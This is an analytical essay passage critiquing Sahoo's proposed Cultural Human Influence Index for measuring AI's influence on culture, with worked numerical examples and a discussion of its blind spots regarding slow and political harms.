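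People can notice a harm and still not act. Suppose 20 of the 30 families in a school class think AI friends are bad for their children. Each would take the AI friend away only if at least 15 other families did the same, because otherwise their child would be left out. All 20 would act together, but none would go first. A pledge that took effect once 16 families had signed would solve the problem.

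This explains why people might fail to stop a harm, but the difficulty isn't specific to culture, since firms and governments face it too. It is also easier to detect than Sahoo's problem, because the 20 families would tell a researcher that they objected, whereas families whose values had changed would see no need for a pledge.

The two problems could combine if the harm came slowly. The commenter who raised climate change suggested that a harm might become obvious only after AI content had changed people's ability to recognise and resist it. The gold statues are an easy case, because most people still hold their old values when the harm appears. If attitudes shifted a little each year, a large majority might never see the harm while still caring about it. The critic's optimism therefore depends on harms becoming visible early, which neither he nor the commenter could show.

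### Sahoo's index of human influence

Because Sahoo does not trust people to notice, he wants governments to measure. His Cultural Human Influence Index gives a country or region a score between 0 and 1,

index = wₚπₚ + wₛπₛ + wᵣπᵣ + w_dπ_d,

where the four scores π measure production, selection, participation and diversity, and the weights w add up to 1. The examples in the table are invented.

| Score | Formula | Example | Result |
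|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 − (v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …), where a is AI's share of the attention people give to a field such as music, and v is the field's weight | Music and books count equally, and AI makes 20% of the music people hear and none of the books they read | 0.9 |
| Selection | (r₁h₁ + r₂h₂ + …) / (r₁ + r₂ + …), where r is a channel's reach and h the share of its choices that people meaningfully oversee | Human editors run a radio station that reaches 3 million people, and an automated feed reaches 7 million | 0.3 |
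| Participation | Time socialising with people / time socialising with people or AI | 19 hours a week with people and 1 with AI | 0.95 |
| Diversity | Variety of AI output / variety of human output, up to a maximum of 1 | AI output is four fifths as varied | 0.8 |

With equal weights, the index is

(0.9 + 0.3 + 0.95 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.7375.

Suppose that AI's share of the music people hear rises from 20% to 60%. The production score falls to 0.7, but the index falls only to 0.6875, so a large change for musicians would look small in the index. Sahoo partly avoids this problem by using the separate scores to trigger reviews. If any of them falls by more than a set number of percentage points within 12 months, regulators must hold a review, and the companies responsible must justify their products.

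The diversity score uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread over categories. If the categories have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Suppose people in a region write equally in four languages, while 70% of AI output is in one of them and 10% in each of the others. The human entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the AI entropy is about 0.94, so the diversity score is 0.94 / 1.39, or about 0.68.

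This score can improve while culture gets worse. If people copied the AI until their writing was also split 70/10/10/10, the score would rise from 0.68 to 1. Sahoo acknowledges that the human baseline may narrow, and says the minimum score would then need recalibrating. A simpler safeguard would be to keep using a baseline from before AI was common. Entropy also doesn't depend on which category is largest. In a region where 70% of human writing is in Welsh and 10% in English, AI output with those two shares reversed would still score 1.

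Sahoo's proposed citizens' assemblies would also set the weights and the level of decline that triggers a review. He wants members drawn by lot, with guaranteed places for groups such as Indigenous peoples and linguistic minorities. This fits poorly with the strong version of his claim, because people drawn by lot from a captured public would be captured too. Early decisions might protect later generations, but Sahoo also wants the assemblies to renew them regularly so that they do not freeze a community's identity. A later assembly could therefore make a review harder to trigger because its members no longer saw anything to worry about.

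### Whether the index would catch political effects

Sahoo claims in Proposition C.4 that, under his scheme, cultural harm cannot spread undetected to the economy and politics for longer than the review period. In his proof sketch, he argues that as harm spreads, it changes how people take part in culture and makes their values and political preferences more alike. These changes lower the participation or diversity score, which triggers a review. The result depends on accurate measurement and working enforcement, and Sahoo presents it as a proof of concept that still needs empirical testing.

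Sahoo's proof also assumes that political effects show up in the scores, but his formulas give little reason to expect that. The diversity score measures how varied AI output is, not how varied people's political preferences are. A chatbot could write in forty languages and many styles while persuading all its users of the same policy. Harm could also make people more divided instead of more alike, as Sahoo thinks social media did.

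These scores would probably miss a change like the shift in political priorities among some X users. X's algorithm seems to have caused that shift partly by leading users to follow human activists, which did not require them to spend time with an AI companion or read AI-written text. The selection score would not necessarily change either, because it measures whether people oversee the choices and not which way the choices lean, so an automated feed that started to favour one party would score the same as before.

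The review trigger can also miss slow changes. If it requires a fall of more than 0.05 in a year, a participation score that falls by 0.04 every year drops from 0.95 to 0.55 in ten years without a review. A fixed minimum for each score would solve this. Sahoo mentions warning thresholds elsewhere, but his proof relies on the speed of the decline.

The index might still be useful as a record of who makes, chooses and discusses culture. It does not measure any effect on law, so it cannot test Sahoo's chain from culture to regulation. To test it, researchers would also need to survey the same people every year about their values and the AI rules they want, starting before AI becomes common in their community. They would need a record of each AI bill showing who drafted it, who lobbied for it, how legislators voted and whether it loosened or tightened the rules.

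Researchers could use those data to check whether communities whose scores fell later changed their values, and whether looser laws followed there more often than in places with the same AI products and similar lobbying. In the early interviews, participants could also write down which future changes they would regard as a loss. Ten years later, researchers could show them their answers and ask what had changed their minds.
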